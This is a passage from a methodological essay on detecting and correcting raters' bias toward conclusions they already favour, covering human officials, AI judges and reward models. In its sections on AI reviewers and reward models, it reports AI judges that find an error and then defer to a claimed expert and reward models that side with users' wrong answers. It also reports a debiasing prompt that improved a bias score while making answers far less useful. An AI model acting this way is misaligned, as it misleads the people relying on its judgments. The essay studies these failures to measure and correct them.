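| After a correction that makes officials suspicious | 70% | 41% | 0.8 | 65% |

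(The last column assumes that half the memos are flawed.) The two corrections would get the same result in a study that used only flawed memos. But the suspicious officials are no better at recognising errors than before, and they now reject four times as many sound memos. So the test also has to include sound memos, some with advice the officials agree with and some with advice they disagree with.

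Prior-agreement bias can affect either quantity. In the rating model, suppose an official complains whenever the rating falls below some cut-off. Then *d*′ depends on *a*, the response to quality, relative to the noise. The premium for agreement, *b*, has the same effect as lowering the cut-off for congenial memos, so the official lets more of them through, sound or flawed. If the official also reads congenial memos less carefully, *a* is lower for them too. A warning about favouritism might equalise the cut-offs without making the official read more carefully, so researchers should compare both *d*′ and the false-alarm rate between congenial and uncongenial memos.

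Another way to deal with the cut-off is to remove it by making evaluators choose between a sound version and a flawed one. *Tampered ML* (2026) gives AI judges a sound research proposal paired with a minimally altered, flawed version. A judge who has to choose one cannot score better by reporting more errors. Under the usual assumptions, an official with a *d*′ of 0.8 would pick the sound memo about 70% of the time, and one with a *d*′ of 1.8 about 90%. Both memos in a pair must reach the same conclusion, or the official could choose the one they agree with. The drawback is that the official knows one of the memos is flawed, which officials aren't told when they receive memos in the ordinary way.

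### Planted errors and AI reviewers

AI systems now do much of the reviewing, and several recent studies plant errors to test them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. But GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and the commercial tool made 125. Litvak did not check whether the other comments were correct, so GPT-5.5 may have caught more errors partly because it flags problems more readily. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.5 without extra reasoning made 704 comments and caught only 66 errors.

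Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did include clean copies. They planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning and tested twelve reviewing systems. On the machine-learning papers, replacing a one-sentence prompt with detailed instructions raised GPT-5.5's detection rate from 64% to 81%. False complaints about the 15 clean copies fell from 12 to 9, so the higher detection rate seems to reflect a real gain in ability.

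However, Zubeldia and colleagues' published false-positive rate rose from 9% to 13%. They define it as the share of all complaints that are false complaints about clean copies, and the total number of complaints had dropped from 131 to 69. Their measure is useful to an author deciding whether to trust a complaint, but how often a sound memo receives a false complaint is a better measure for comparing a rater before and after a correction.

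These were all objective errors that could be located in the text, such as a changed sign or percentages that add up to more than 100%. Faulty reasoning may be harder to detect. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) altered the research logic of nearly 150 papers and found that the automatic reviewers of the time did not detect the changes.

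Neither Litvak nor Zubeldia and colleagues varied whether reviewers would welcome a paper's conclusion. The closest recent experiment, *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), varied the verdict that AI judges expected. Four AI models judged whether other AI systems had completed tasks such as moving a database. The judges could inspect the database or run the code themselves, and automatic tests supplied the right answers. The failures in the work occurred naturally rather than being planted.

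Each judge gave a verdict, then judged the same work again with a note claiming that a domain expert had reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct. On four of the five sets of tasks, the note was more likely to make judges fail good work than pass bad work.

For the two Claude models tested, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion and then deferred to the expert in about 70% of the harmful changes. So an AI judge can find an error and still not report it. An expert's note isn't quite a prior, but an expectation can affect people in a similar way. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that people who first saw an AI system's answer tended to keep favouring it, even under conditions designed to prevent this.

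Brown and colleagues tested four corrections on one of the judges. The best was a one-line instruction to distrust any earlier verdict and rely on the evidence. It cut harmful changes from 18% of right verdicts to 5%, but it also cut helpful changes from 30% of wrong verdicts to 12%. If we count helpful changes as hits and harmful ones as false alarms, *d*′ rose from 0.39 to 0.47. The judge changed far fewer verdicts but became only slightly better at distinguishing wrong verdicts from right ones. Even this small gain may be overstated, since Brown and colleagues wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would face.

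A more direct test would combine the two designs. Researchers could assign AI judges a belief about public provision, as Carro and colleagues did with other subjects, then give them both versions of the memo, each with and without the division error.

### Estimating the errors nobody planted

Memos also contain natural errors, which their writers made by accident. *Error seeding* estimates how many of these the raters missed by assuming that raters find natural errors at the same rate as planted ones. If raters find a share *s* of the planted errors and *n* natural errors, the estimated total of natural errors is *n*/*s*, of which the raters missed *n*/*s* − *n*.

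Suppose researchers plant 20 errors in a set of memos and produce both versions of each.

| | Planted errors found | Natural errors found | Estimated natural errors | Estimated natural errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncongenial version | 16 of 20 (80%) | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Congenial version | 8 of 20 (40%) | 6 | 15 | 9 |

The two versions differ only in their labels, so they contain the same natural errors and the two estimates should match. If the estimates had been 15 and 30, agreeing with the advice would be affecting the detection of planted and natural errors differently, and the planted ones would be a poor measure of the bias.

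The two estimates can match and still be wrong, because the method assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones. If natural errors were half as likely to be found as planted ones in both versions, counts of 12 and 6 would still give estimates of 15, but the true number would be 30. Raters would have missed 18 and 24 errors instead of 3 and 9. Someone also has to confirm that the natural errors raters report are real. If 3 of the 12 were false alarms, the first estimate would drop from 15 to about 11.

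Litvak suggests estimating the number of natural errors separately for each type. If reviewers catch 10% of the planted errors of some type, there are probably ten times as many natural errors of that type as they report. This accounts for some types being harder to catch than others, but it fails for any type that nobody catches, because there is nothing to multiply.

Researchers could avoid artificial errors by using real ones from papers that were later corrected or retracted, as the SPOT benchmark does. But a reviewer with a search engine may find the correction notice. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that a search won't find an error the researchers have just invented.

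### What planted errors leave out

If everyone or no one finds a planted error, detection rates will be the same for congenial and uncongenial memos, however biased the raters are. Litvak's first errors were so basic that the AI models found them all, and it took several more attempts to produce useful ones. Researchers should try out errors on people with no strong view and keep those that perhaps half of them notice. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors at three levels of severity, which also guards against a test that is too easy or too hard.

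Raters may also learn to expect planted errors. An official who has found an absurd sum in each of three test memos will look for one in the fourth, whatever it recommends, and may go back to old habits once the test is over. Knowing about a study may not matter much. In a 1998 experiment that Boudreau describes, Godlee and colleagues told four groups of *BMJ* reviewers that their review was part of a study and did not tell a fifth. Each group found about two of the eight planted errors on average. But those reviewers did not know that the study involved planted errors, and they saw only one paper. Officials who rate memos every week would be harder to surprise, so most of their memos should contain no planted error, and the types of error should vary. If a correction trains officials on mistakes in division, the test afterwards should include other mistakes.

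Omissions are harder to catch. In Litvak's study, seven of the 100 errors were missed by every system, and Litvak had created all seven by deleting information. One deletion was a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, they might have tried many analyses and published the one that worked, but no system mentioned this possibility.

Policy memos can also mislead without containing a false sentence. A memo might describe five towns that saved money by contracting out and leave out six where costs rose. Researchers could give some officials the full list and others the shortened one, swap the labels as before, and see who asks about other towns. Scoring the answers is harder than scoring a division error, because there is no agreed list of what a memo must include, and the scorer may also have a view on contracting out. If officials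 become good at catching false sums but not missing towns, a system trained on their ratings could still earn high scores by telling them only the facts they like.

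## When does the evidence show that the remaining bias is small?

Suppose that, after a correction, researchers give 50 officials a congenial memo each and another 50 an equally good uncongenial one. The officials accept 28 of the congenial memos and 23 of the uncongenial ones. The gap of 10 percentage points isn't statistically significant (*p* is about 0.3), but that doesn't show that the correction removed the bias. With so few officials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 points in favor of the uncongenial memos to almost 30 points in favor of the congenial ones.

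Psychology researchers very often mistake a non-significant result for a sign that there is no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals that discussed a non-significant result. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles make this mistake, while only 4% to 8% explicitly say that the effect may exist but the study failed to find it. None of the 599 stated what size of effect would be too small to matter.

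### Testing for a small gap

No study can show that a bias is exactly zero. Researchers can show that it is smaller than a tolerance margin, which they fix before the test. (The right margin depends on what training would do with the remaining bias. The 10 points used below are only an illustration.)

The usual method is an *equivalence test*, which combines two one-sided tests and is explained in Lakens's *Equivalence Tests* (2017). With a 10-point margin, researchers test the hypothesis that the true gap is +10 points or more and the hypothesis that it is −10 points or less. If they reject both at the 5% level, they can conclude that the gap lies between the two limits. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because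 it leaves out 5% on each side, matching the 5% level of each test.

The two kinds of test together allow four outcomes, shown here for invented studies with acceptance rates near 50%.

| Ratings per group | Observed gap | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Conclusion with a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 points | −14 to 18 | No | Undetermined |
| 600 | 2 points | −3 to 7 | No | Small enough |
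| 5,000 | 3 points | 1 to 5 | Yes | Real, but small enough |
| 600 | 12 points | 7 to 17 | Yes | Bias remains, and may exceed the margin |

The studies in the first two rows found the same gap, but only the larger study gives evidence that the correction worked. The third study gives the most precise evidence that little bias remains, even though it would count as a failure under an ordinary significance test.

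A researcher who saw the second result before choosing a margin could pick 7 points and claim a pass. When no margin was fixed in advance, reporting which effects the data rule out is more honest. Zhang and Yang (2026) do this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, which examines what happens when developers replace an AI judge with a newer version. Giving both versions the same facts closed little of the gap between their scores, and they report that the data exclude an effect of 0.143 standard deviations or more. This does not show whether an effect of 0.14, which the data do not exclude, would matter.

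If the task justifies part of the agreement effect, researchers have to subtract that part before the test, and any uncertainty about its size widens the interval.

A *non-inferiority test* uses only one of the two one-sided tests. It can show that something has not worsened by more than a set amount, as when Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, checked that their corrections had not lowered reward models' accuracy by more than 5 points. It is the wrong test for residual bias because it ignores overcorrection. If officials now accept congenial memos 25 points *less* often than equally good uncongenial ones, the gap is −25, which would still pass a test that it is below +10.

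### How many ratings are needed?

For acceptance rates near 50%, Lakens's formula for the number of ratings in each group becomes

*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / margin²

The 1.645 sets the error rate of each test at 5%. The 1.282 gives the study an 80% chance of passing if the true gap is zero, and 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when half the answers are yes. A margin of 10 points (0.10) requires about 430 independent ratings of congenial memos and 430 of uncongenial ones, while a margin of 3 points requires about 4,760 of each.

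Those numbers are for a correction that worked perfectly. If it left a true gap of 5 points, the study would need about 1,240 ratings per group for the same chance of showing that the gap is under 10. A study the size of Carro and colleagues' debate condition, with 92 people, could not show this, whatever gap it observed, because with 46 ratings per group the interval would extend 17 points on either side of the observed gap.

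The ratings also have to be independent, and ratings by the same person usually are not. One official may accept nearly everything and another almost nothing. If each person gives *m* ratings, and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, the required number of ratings grows by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With 20 ratings per person and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 430 ratings needed per group become about 1,250, and the 4,760 become about 13,800. Asking the same people for more ratings helps less and less, because at this correlation one person's ratings never carry more information than ten independent ones. A study that needs 430 independent ratings per group therefore needs at least 43 people per group, however many ratings each person gives.

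The correlation can be much higher than 0.1. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of ratings of emojis chosen by language models, differences between annotators made up 29.1% of the random variation. At a correlation of 0.29, the design effect for 20 ratings is about 6.5. Asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly is even less useful. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025), seven models each judged every item ten times. On one of the two test sets, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

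The design effect of 2.9 applies when each official sees only congenial or only uncongenial memos. If every official rates both kinds, a generous official raises both acceptance rates, and the generosity cancels out in the difference between them. *Who Gets Named* (2026) warns that applying the design effect to such a comparison corrects in the wrong direction. Researchers can calculate the gap between the two rates for each official and test the average gap. They still need enough officials, since some will be more partial than others. For standard errors that adjust for repeated ratings, *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 people or other clusters as the usual minimum, because with fewer the standard errors tend to be too small.

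### A check that always reads zero

Even a large study can pass an equivalence test for the wrong reason, especially when the organisers correct ratings by measuring officials' priors and subtracting the priors' estimated effect.

Suppose they ask each official one question about support for public provision. The answers will contain random error, because some people answer carelessly, have mixed feelings or can't tell which box fits them. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people (Alwin and Krosnick, 1991, *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*). *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv, 2015) estimates that error makes up 30% to 40% of the variation in measures of people's attitude to risk, a reliability of 0.6 to 0.7. A single question can be less reliable, and *Statistically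 Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) describes 0.4 as fairly typical in psychology.

Take a reliability of 0.6, and suppose that each extra step of true support for public provision adds 10 points out of 100 to an official's rating of the keep-public memo. Let *P* be the official's true support, *M* the measured support and *e* the error. Leaving out everything unrelated to the official's beliefs:

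*M* = *P* + *e*

rating = 10*P*

Officials whose answers differ by one step differ by only 0.6 of a step in true support, on average, because the rest of the difference is error. The organisers therefore find that ratings rise by 6 points per step of *M*, and they subtract 6*M*:

corrected rating = 10*P* − 6(*P* + *e*) = 4*P* − 6*e*

So 4 of the original 10 points remain. To check the result, the organisers compare the corrected ratings with *M* again. Ratings used to rise by 6 points per step of *M*, and the organisers have subtracted exactly 6 points per step, so they find a slope of zero. They would find zero at any reliability, even at 0.1, where the correction would leave 9 of the 10 points.

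More data won't reveal the problem, because as the study grows, the interval narrows around this false zero and the correction passes the equivalence test more easily. Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate the underlying error with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. Adjusting for the recorded temperature removes the link between them. In simulations of 120 days, adjusting instead for people's impressions of the heat, with a reliability of 0.4, left a significant but spurious link 92% of the time.

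A second measure of the prior can reveal the remaining 4 points if it is kept out of the correction. Suppose this measure, *M*₂, has the same reliability as the first but its own independent error. The 4*P* in the corrected ratings then produces a slope of 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 points per step of *M*₂, while the −6*e* adds nothing because *e* is unrelated to *M*₂. Dividing 2.4 by the reliability gives the true remaining effect, 4 points. The reliability can come from the correlation between the two measures, which is 0.6 if their errors are independent. The equivalence test should use the 4-point estimate and its interval, because the 2.4-point slope could pass a 3-point margin only because the second measure is noisy too.

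If officials remember their first answers and repeat them, the two errors will be correlated. A correlation of 0.5 would lower the slope from 2.4 to 1.2, and identical errors would return it to zero. Asking different questions on a different day makes this less likely. But Alwin and Krosnick call it "a grave error to infer validity from reliability," and both sets of questions could still miss the belief that matters, for example by asking about public services in general when the officials actually object to one contractor.

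Better measurement also improves the correction. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder found in *The Strength of Issues* (2008) that averaging many questions on the same issue removes much of the error. By a standard formula, six comparable questions, each with a reliability of 0.4, have a combined reliability of 0.8. Adjusting for their average would leave 2 of the 10 points, compared with 6 for a single question.

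Tests of corrections to reward models can be circular in a similar way. Fein and colleagues note that some earlier methods for removing a preference for long answers look successful when judged by the link between length and score across all prompts pooled together, which is the statistic they were designed to improve. The same methods may not work as well when the scores are used to choose among several answers to one prompt, as developers often do.

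### Opposite biases can average to zero

Suppose a warning about favouritism makes officials with mild views overcorrect, so they accept memos they agree with 6 percentage points less often than equally good memos they disagree with. Officials with firm views ignore the warning and still accept memos they agree with 14 points more often. If 70% of officials have mild views and 30% have firm ones, the average gap is zero even though both groups are biased.

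Opposite changes in different groups of people can also cancel out in an average. In Christensen and Moynihan's study of councillors and citizens, the gap rose by 19 points in one group and fell by 17 in the other. Pooling equal numbers from each group would have shown a change of only 1 point. Carro and colleagues' AI judges also moved in opposite directions while their average barely changed.

Biases can also cancel across topics. If officials score memos they already agree with 8 points too high on elder care and 8 points too low on road maintenance, the average bias is zero. But a reward model can learn both biases, because a memo's text shows its topic. A system trained with that reward model will then agree with officials too much about elder care and disagree with them too much about roads. Zhang and Yang found a comparable reversal when two versions of Google's Gemma judged research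 proposals. Which version was stricter depended on the proposal's quality.

An average bias near zero may also come from a judge that gives nearly every item the same score. When Zhang and Yang replaced one version of Mistral Small with the next, the new version gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, though it still wrote specific comments on each. Scores this uniform would show almost no agreement effect on any subject. An equivalence test for bias therefore needs a second test alongside it, such as a non-inferiority test showing that raters can still tell sound memos from flawed ones.

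### Every group has to pass

Researchers should report the residual bias for each important topic and group, and base the verdict on the worst result. They need to list the topics and groups before seeing the results, because anyone who searches through enough of them will find both good and bad results.

How to allow for multiple tests depends on the claim. To support the claim that *every* group is within the margin, each group can be tested at the 5% level without adjusting for the number of tests. If any group is outside the margin, all the groups can pass only if that one passes by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) describes the same logic within a single equivalence test, where both one-sided tests must succeed and the larger *p*-value determines the result.

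A good correction can easily fail if every group has to pass. If eight groups each have 430 congenial and 430 uncongenial ratings, and the true gap is zero in all of them, each group has an 80% chance of passing, but the chance that all eight pass is only 17%. Raising that to 80% takes about 740 ratings of each kind per group, or nearly 12,000 independent ratings in total. A small group that fails because its interval is too wide belongs under "undetermined" and needs more data.

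Claiming that *some* groups passed requires a stricter rule. If developers test eight groups and use the correction only in those that pass, they have up to eight chances to approve a group outside the margin. If all eight groups were exactly at the limit, at least one would pass by chance about a third of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni method, divides the 5% error rate by eight, so each group's 98.75% interval must fit inside the margin. Zhang and Yang applied a less strict rule to eleven results, limiting the expected share of findings that are false. Under that rule, a shift with a *p*-value of about 0.045 no longer counted as significant.

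The largest observed gap also tends to be larger than the largest true gap. With eight groups of this size and no bias in any of them, the largest observed gap would still average about 5 points. Intervals for every group show how much of a bad result could be due to chance.

### Agreement among raters proves little

Agreement among raters after a correction doesn't show that the remaining bias is small, because raters who share a prior will also agree. Suppose ten officials have the same 2-point premium for agreement as the official in the first example, and eight favour public provision while two favour contracting out. When they compare the sound memo for contracting out with the weaker memo for keeping the service public, the eight choose the weaker memo and the two choose the sound one. Dropping the two dissenters as unreliable would raise agreement from 80% to 100% and remove the only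 correct answers.

Shared working conditions can have the same effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers raters whose judgment shifts under strain. If 20% of ratings come from raters under strain, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer, the overall preference shifts by 3 points. Adding raters who work under the same conditions doesn't reduce that shift. The shift is also harder to measure when ratings are correlated. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

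Among AI judges, unanimous errors are far more common than they would be if the judges erred independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared the labels that nine models from seven families gave to 1,000 pairs of sentences with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous judgments were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same ability. The models' errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to only about two independent judges.

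Agreement is more informative when it comes from people with opposed priors. If officials who favour public provision and officials who favour contracting out give the same memos the same average scores, their views on that question are probably not affecting the ratings. They may still share another bias, such as a preference for memos that recommend spending less.

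## How can correction methods be compared fairly?

Published results are a poor guide to which correction best reduces prior-agreement bias, because researchers test different methods on different questions and raters. A correction tested on people with weak opinions may leave a smaller bias than one tested on committed partisans, even if it is the worse method. To compare the methods fairly, researchers have to test them all on the same questions and raters.

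### A common test

Suppose the municipality is considering three corrections for officials who rate elder-care memos: a warning about favouritism, hiding each memo's recommendation until the official has rated its reasoning, and subtracting the estimated effect of measured priors. Researchers randomly assign each official to one of these corrections or no correction. All four groups rate the same memos, and the researchers set one tolerance margin for all groups in advance.

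Each method should be tested on a different group of officials, because habits from one method could carry over to the next. A group that uses no correction shows how much bias there was to remove. A remaining gap of 4 points is a good result if the gap would otherwise have been 20, but not if it would have been 5. The officials should also resemble the people who will do the real rating, since having to justify an answer made councillors more biased but seemed to help other citizens.

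The people who develop a correction shouldn't see the test memos, so they need a separate set for trying out wordings or statistical models. Picking the method with the best score also tends to overstate how good that method is. If five equally good methods each have a standard error of 3 points, the top scorer will look about 3.5 points better than it is, on average. The researchers should therefore test the winner again on new memos.

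Here is an invented score sheet:

| | No correction | Warning | Hidden recommendation | Adjusting for priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance gap, elder care | 20 points | 1 point | 4 points | 3 points |
| Worst overcorrection in any group | None | −12 points | None | −2 points |
| Sound memo rated above a weaker one | 70% | 64% | 75% | 77% |
| Acceptance gap, road maintenance | 18 points | 2 points | 5 points | 14 points |
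| Time per memo | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 11 minutes | 7 minutes |

The warning has the smallest average gap, but it makes officials worse at recognising sound memos, and one group overcorrects by 12 points, which the average doesn't show. Adjusting for priors works well for elder care but leaves most of the bias for road maintenance, because the organisers only asked officials about elder care. Hiding the recommendation works on both subjects but takes nearly twice as long. A municipality that only needs ratings of elder-care memos could reasonably choose the adjustment, while a developer training a general-purpose system should probably hide the recommendation despite the extra time.

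### Removing a direction from a reward model

Fein and colleagues followed much of this protocol in their study of reward models. They tried the same kind of correction on several biases in five reward models, four recent ones and an older one based on the DeBERTa model.

Before a reward model scores an answer, it turns the question and answer into a long list of numbers called an *activation*. To find the direction that represents length, the researchers gave each model long and short correct answers to the same questions. They subtracted the average activation for the short answers from the average for the long ones, and scaled the result to length 1. If *p* is this direction and *h* is the activation for a new answer, the corrected activation is

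*h*′ = *h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*

where *p* · *h* measures how far *h* extends along *p*. With only two numbers, *p* might be (0.6, 0.8) and *h* might be (5, 5). Then *p* · *h* is 7, so the correction subtracts (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which does not extend along *p* at all. The model calculates its score from what is left, with no retraining. Anything useful that lies along *p* disappears too.

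To measure length bias, the researchers tested whether each model scored a correct answer to a school maths problem above a wrong one. The short correct answers averaged 171 words and the long ones 477. The last two columns give accuracy when the correct answer was long minus accuracy when it was short.

| Reward model | Short correct answer wins | Long correct answer wins | Gap before removal | Gap after removal |
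|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | −5.5 |

DeBERTa has the familiar preference for long answers. The four newer models have the opposite bias, and sometimes score a wrong answer above a correct one because the correct one is long. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for length, so Fein and colleagues interpret the reversal as overcorrection. This is plausible, but they did not test versions of the same models trained without the selected data. Testing only for a preference for long answers would have missed the bias in all four models.

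Removing a direction also worked for expressed uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 23 percentage points on average. After the removal, the effect ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 4. As a side effect, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a plain correct answer above a hedged one only 60% of the time on maths questions it could answer, down from 100%.

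To check whether the corrections had damaged the models, the researchers measured accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models. Average accuracy was 70.1% before correction and between 69.3% and 70.1% afterwards, which passed a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin. They chose 5 points because it is roughly the spread among the top five models on the test's leaderboard. That margin is generous, since a model could drop from first place to fifth and still pass, but average accuracy fell by less than 1 point. The published accuracy results do not include the correction for user agreement.

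### Why user agreement is harder to remove

To test for user agreement, the researchers first found the questions each reward model got right without help. They then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, with wording such as "I think the answer is". The models favoured the wrong answer between 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time. Ignorance is a poor explanation for this, because the models could answer these questions without the suggestion. DeBERTa favoured the user's suggestion 60% of the time when it was right, so its agreement barely depended on whether the user was right.

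The researchers then removed the direction that separated agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. This table shows four of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Agreement is harmful when the model follows a user's wrong answer on a question it gets right unaided, and helpful when it follows a user's right answer on a question it gets wrong unaided.

| Reward model and questions | Harmful agreement | Helpful agreement |
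|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BigBench (varied reasoning tasks) | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, GSM8K-MC (school maths) | 59.6% → 42.2% | 69.1% → 24.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, GSM8K-MC | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |
| DeBERTa, MMLU (exam questions) | 55.3% → 56.9% | 27.8% → 29.4% |

In 17 of the 20 combinations, including those in the first two rows, harmful agreement falls but helpful agreement falls further. In two others, both rise slightly. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on maths, harmful agreement rises and helpful agreement falls.

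Removal can still be worthwhile. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on BigBench, harmful agreement fell by about 20 points and helpful agreement by about 40. If the model chooses the right answer whenever it resists a wrong suggestion, accuracy across these two kinds of question improves as long as the harmful cases are more than twice as common. That could easily be true for a strong reward model, which gets few questions wrong unaided. Developers couldn't make this calculation from a study that reported only the fall in harmful agreement.

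### The best method depends on the test

Fein and colleagues also compared their length correction with one by Huang and colleagues, which estimates how scores change with length across a whole dataset and adjusts for that change. They fitted both methods on 512 maths questions and tested them on 807 others, with each reward model picking the best of 64 answers to each question.

Among answers to the same question, the correlation between length and score had an average size of 0.076 without correction, 0.007 after removing the direction and 0.096 with the rival method. Accuracy was 62.1%, 62.8% and 61.2% respectively. The 0.7-point gain from removing the direction came almost entirely from DeBERTa. Accuracy changed by 0.2 points or less for the four newer models, so the average gain matters little to a developer using one of them.

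Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, describe a method called DIR that can also handle biases that don't lie along a single direction. They train a small additional network to guess from the reward model's activations whether an answer has an unwanted feature. They train the reward model to predict people's preferences while making the guesser fail. In the language of information theory, the aim is to maximise

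*I*(preference; answers) − *λ* × *I*(preference; unwanted feature)

Here "preference" is the reward model's prediction, *I* is mutual information (how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another), and *λ* is the weight given to removing the bias.

To test DIR on sycophancy, Li and colleagues inserted "Yes, you are right." into some of the training answers. In the most heavily altered data, 80% of the training pairs contained the phrase, and it was attached to the preferred answer in 70% of those. The researchers then measured how often each reward model picked the better of two new answers, first without the phrase and then with it added to the worse answer. Accuracy dropped from 86.4% to 79.7% for an ordinary reward model, from 86.4% to 84.0% for an earlier method called InfoRM, and from 87.2% to 86.2% for DIR. They left out other methods because those were designed for length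 bias or had no released code.

This test can't distinguish a good correction from overcorrection. A reward model that marked down every answer containing the phrase would score very well, because the phrase appears only in worse answers. DIR seems to have done some of this. When the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected training answers, and so carried no information, adding it to the worse answer raised DIR's accuracy from 86.2% to 90.3%. The researchers should also have added the phrase to the better answer. An inserted phrase is also very different from a rater's prior, so these results are weak evidence about whether DIR would stop a reward model from learning the officials' preference for public provision.

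DIR improved accuracy less when it corrected for two biases at once. In a setting with less altered data, accuracy with the phrase present was 82.6% without correction, 88.6% when DIR targeted only sycophancy, and 84.4% when it targeted both sycophancy and length.

*PRISM* (Yamamoto and Kuroki, 2026), which is unrelated to the PRISM collection of chatbot ratings, is a method for correcting AI judges without access to their activations. The judge scores a text normally, then again with instructions to give some attribute more weight, and again with instructions to give it less. In one case, the judge gave a news summary a 6, then a 5 when told to give more weight to coverage of the article's content, and a 7 when told to give it less. A regression on human ratings then determines how much of each change to subtract from the judge's normal score.

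The researchers compared PRISM with uncorrected scores and with SAJA and G-Eval, two methods that have the judge rate separate criteria. The table shows how well each method's rankings matched human rankings on held-out texts, where 1 is a perfect match. Jev is a model built for scoring, and Sol is short for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | Summaries, Jev | Summaries, Sol | Stories, Jev | Stories, Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
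| No correction | 0.654 | 0.693 | 0.459 | 0.462 |
| PRISM | 0.705 | 0.706 | 0.599 | 0.546 |
| SAJA (detailed criteria) | 0.745 | 0.707 | 0.549 | 0.528 |
| G-Eval | 0.701 | 0.721 | 0.528 | 0.587 |

PRISM beat the uncorrected scores every time, but it was the best method in only one column. On four further tests, its gains were small enough to be due to chance. It also needs more calls to the model. Correcting Sol's scores for summaries took 38 per news article. Yamamoto and Kuroki did not test whether a correction learned on one task or group of raters works on another. A more basic problem for prior-agreement bias is that PRISM corrects the judge towards human ratings. If those ratings come from officials who favour congenial memos, matching them more closely could increase the bias.

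A method that is best on average can also be a risky choice. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of combining many cheap AI labels with a few expert ones. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the AI's error on the items that experts also labelled and adjusts the overall estimate. For example, suppose an AI system labels 60% of 10,000 memos as sound. On 200 memos that experts also checked, it labels 62% as sound and the experts label 55% as sound. PPI would lower the overall estimate by 7 points, to 53%. The other method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), predicts the expert label for each item and uses the known probability that an expert would check that item.

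Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues ran DSL and PPI on four datasets with labels from four AI models, repeating each test 250 times. DSL usually had the smaller error. On a dataset about misinformation, however, it did worse than PPI and worse than using only the expert labels. The researchers could not find out why. An expert-only comparison would also be useful in tests of prior-agreement bias, because a developer could pay for a few careful expert ratings instead of a complicated correction.

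### Hidden and displaced bias

Some corrections improve the measured bias by making answers less useful. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, found this in a test of social stereotypes. Each question had three possible answers, one of which was "unknown". The test's bias score is

2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ all answers except "unknown") − 1

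so zero means no bias. The researchers added a short phrase to the prompt that was supposed to make the model Mistral-7B draw on what it knew about bias. On questions where the text contained the answer, the bias score improved from 4.7% to 3.1%. But "unknown" answers rose from 13% to 77%, and correct answers fell from 77% to 17%. The formula leaves out "unknown" answers, so the bias score did not register the damage.

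Officials could produce the same effect by ticking "can't tell" on every politically awkward memo. A comparison should therefore count refusals to judge and treat them as errors when the memo contains enough information. Yang and colleagues also ran a test without the "unknown" option. Adding the phrase then lowered correct answers from 88% to 66%, so it did more than make the model cautious.

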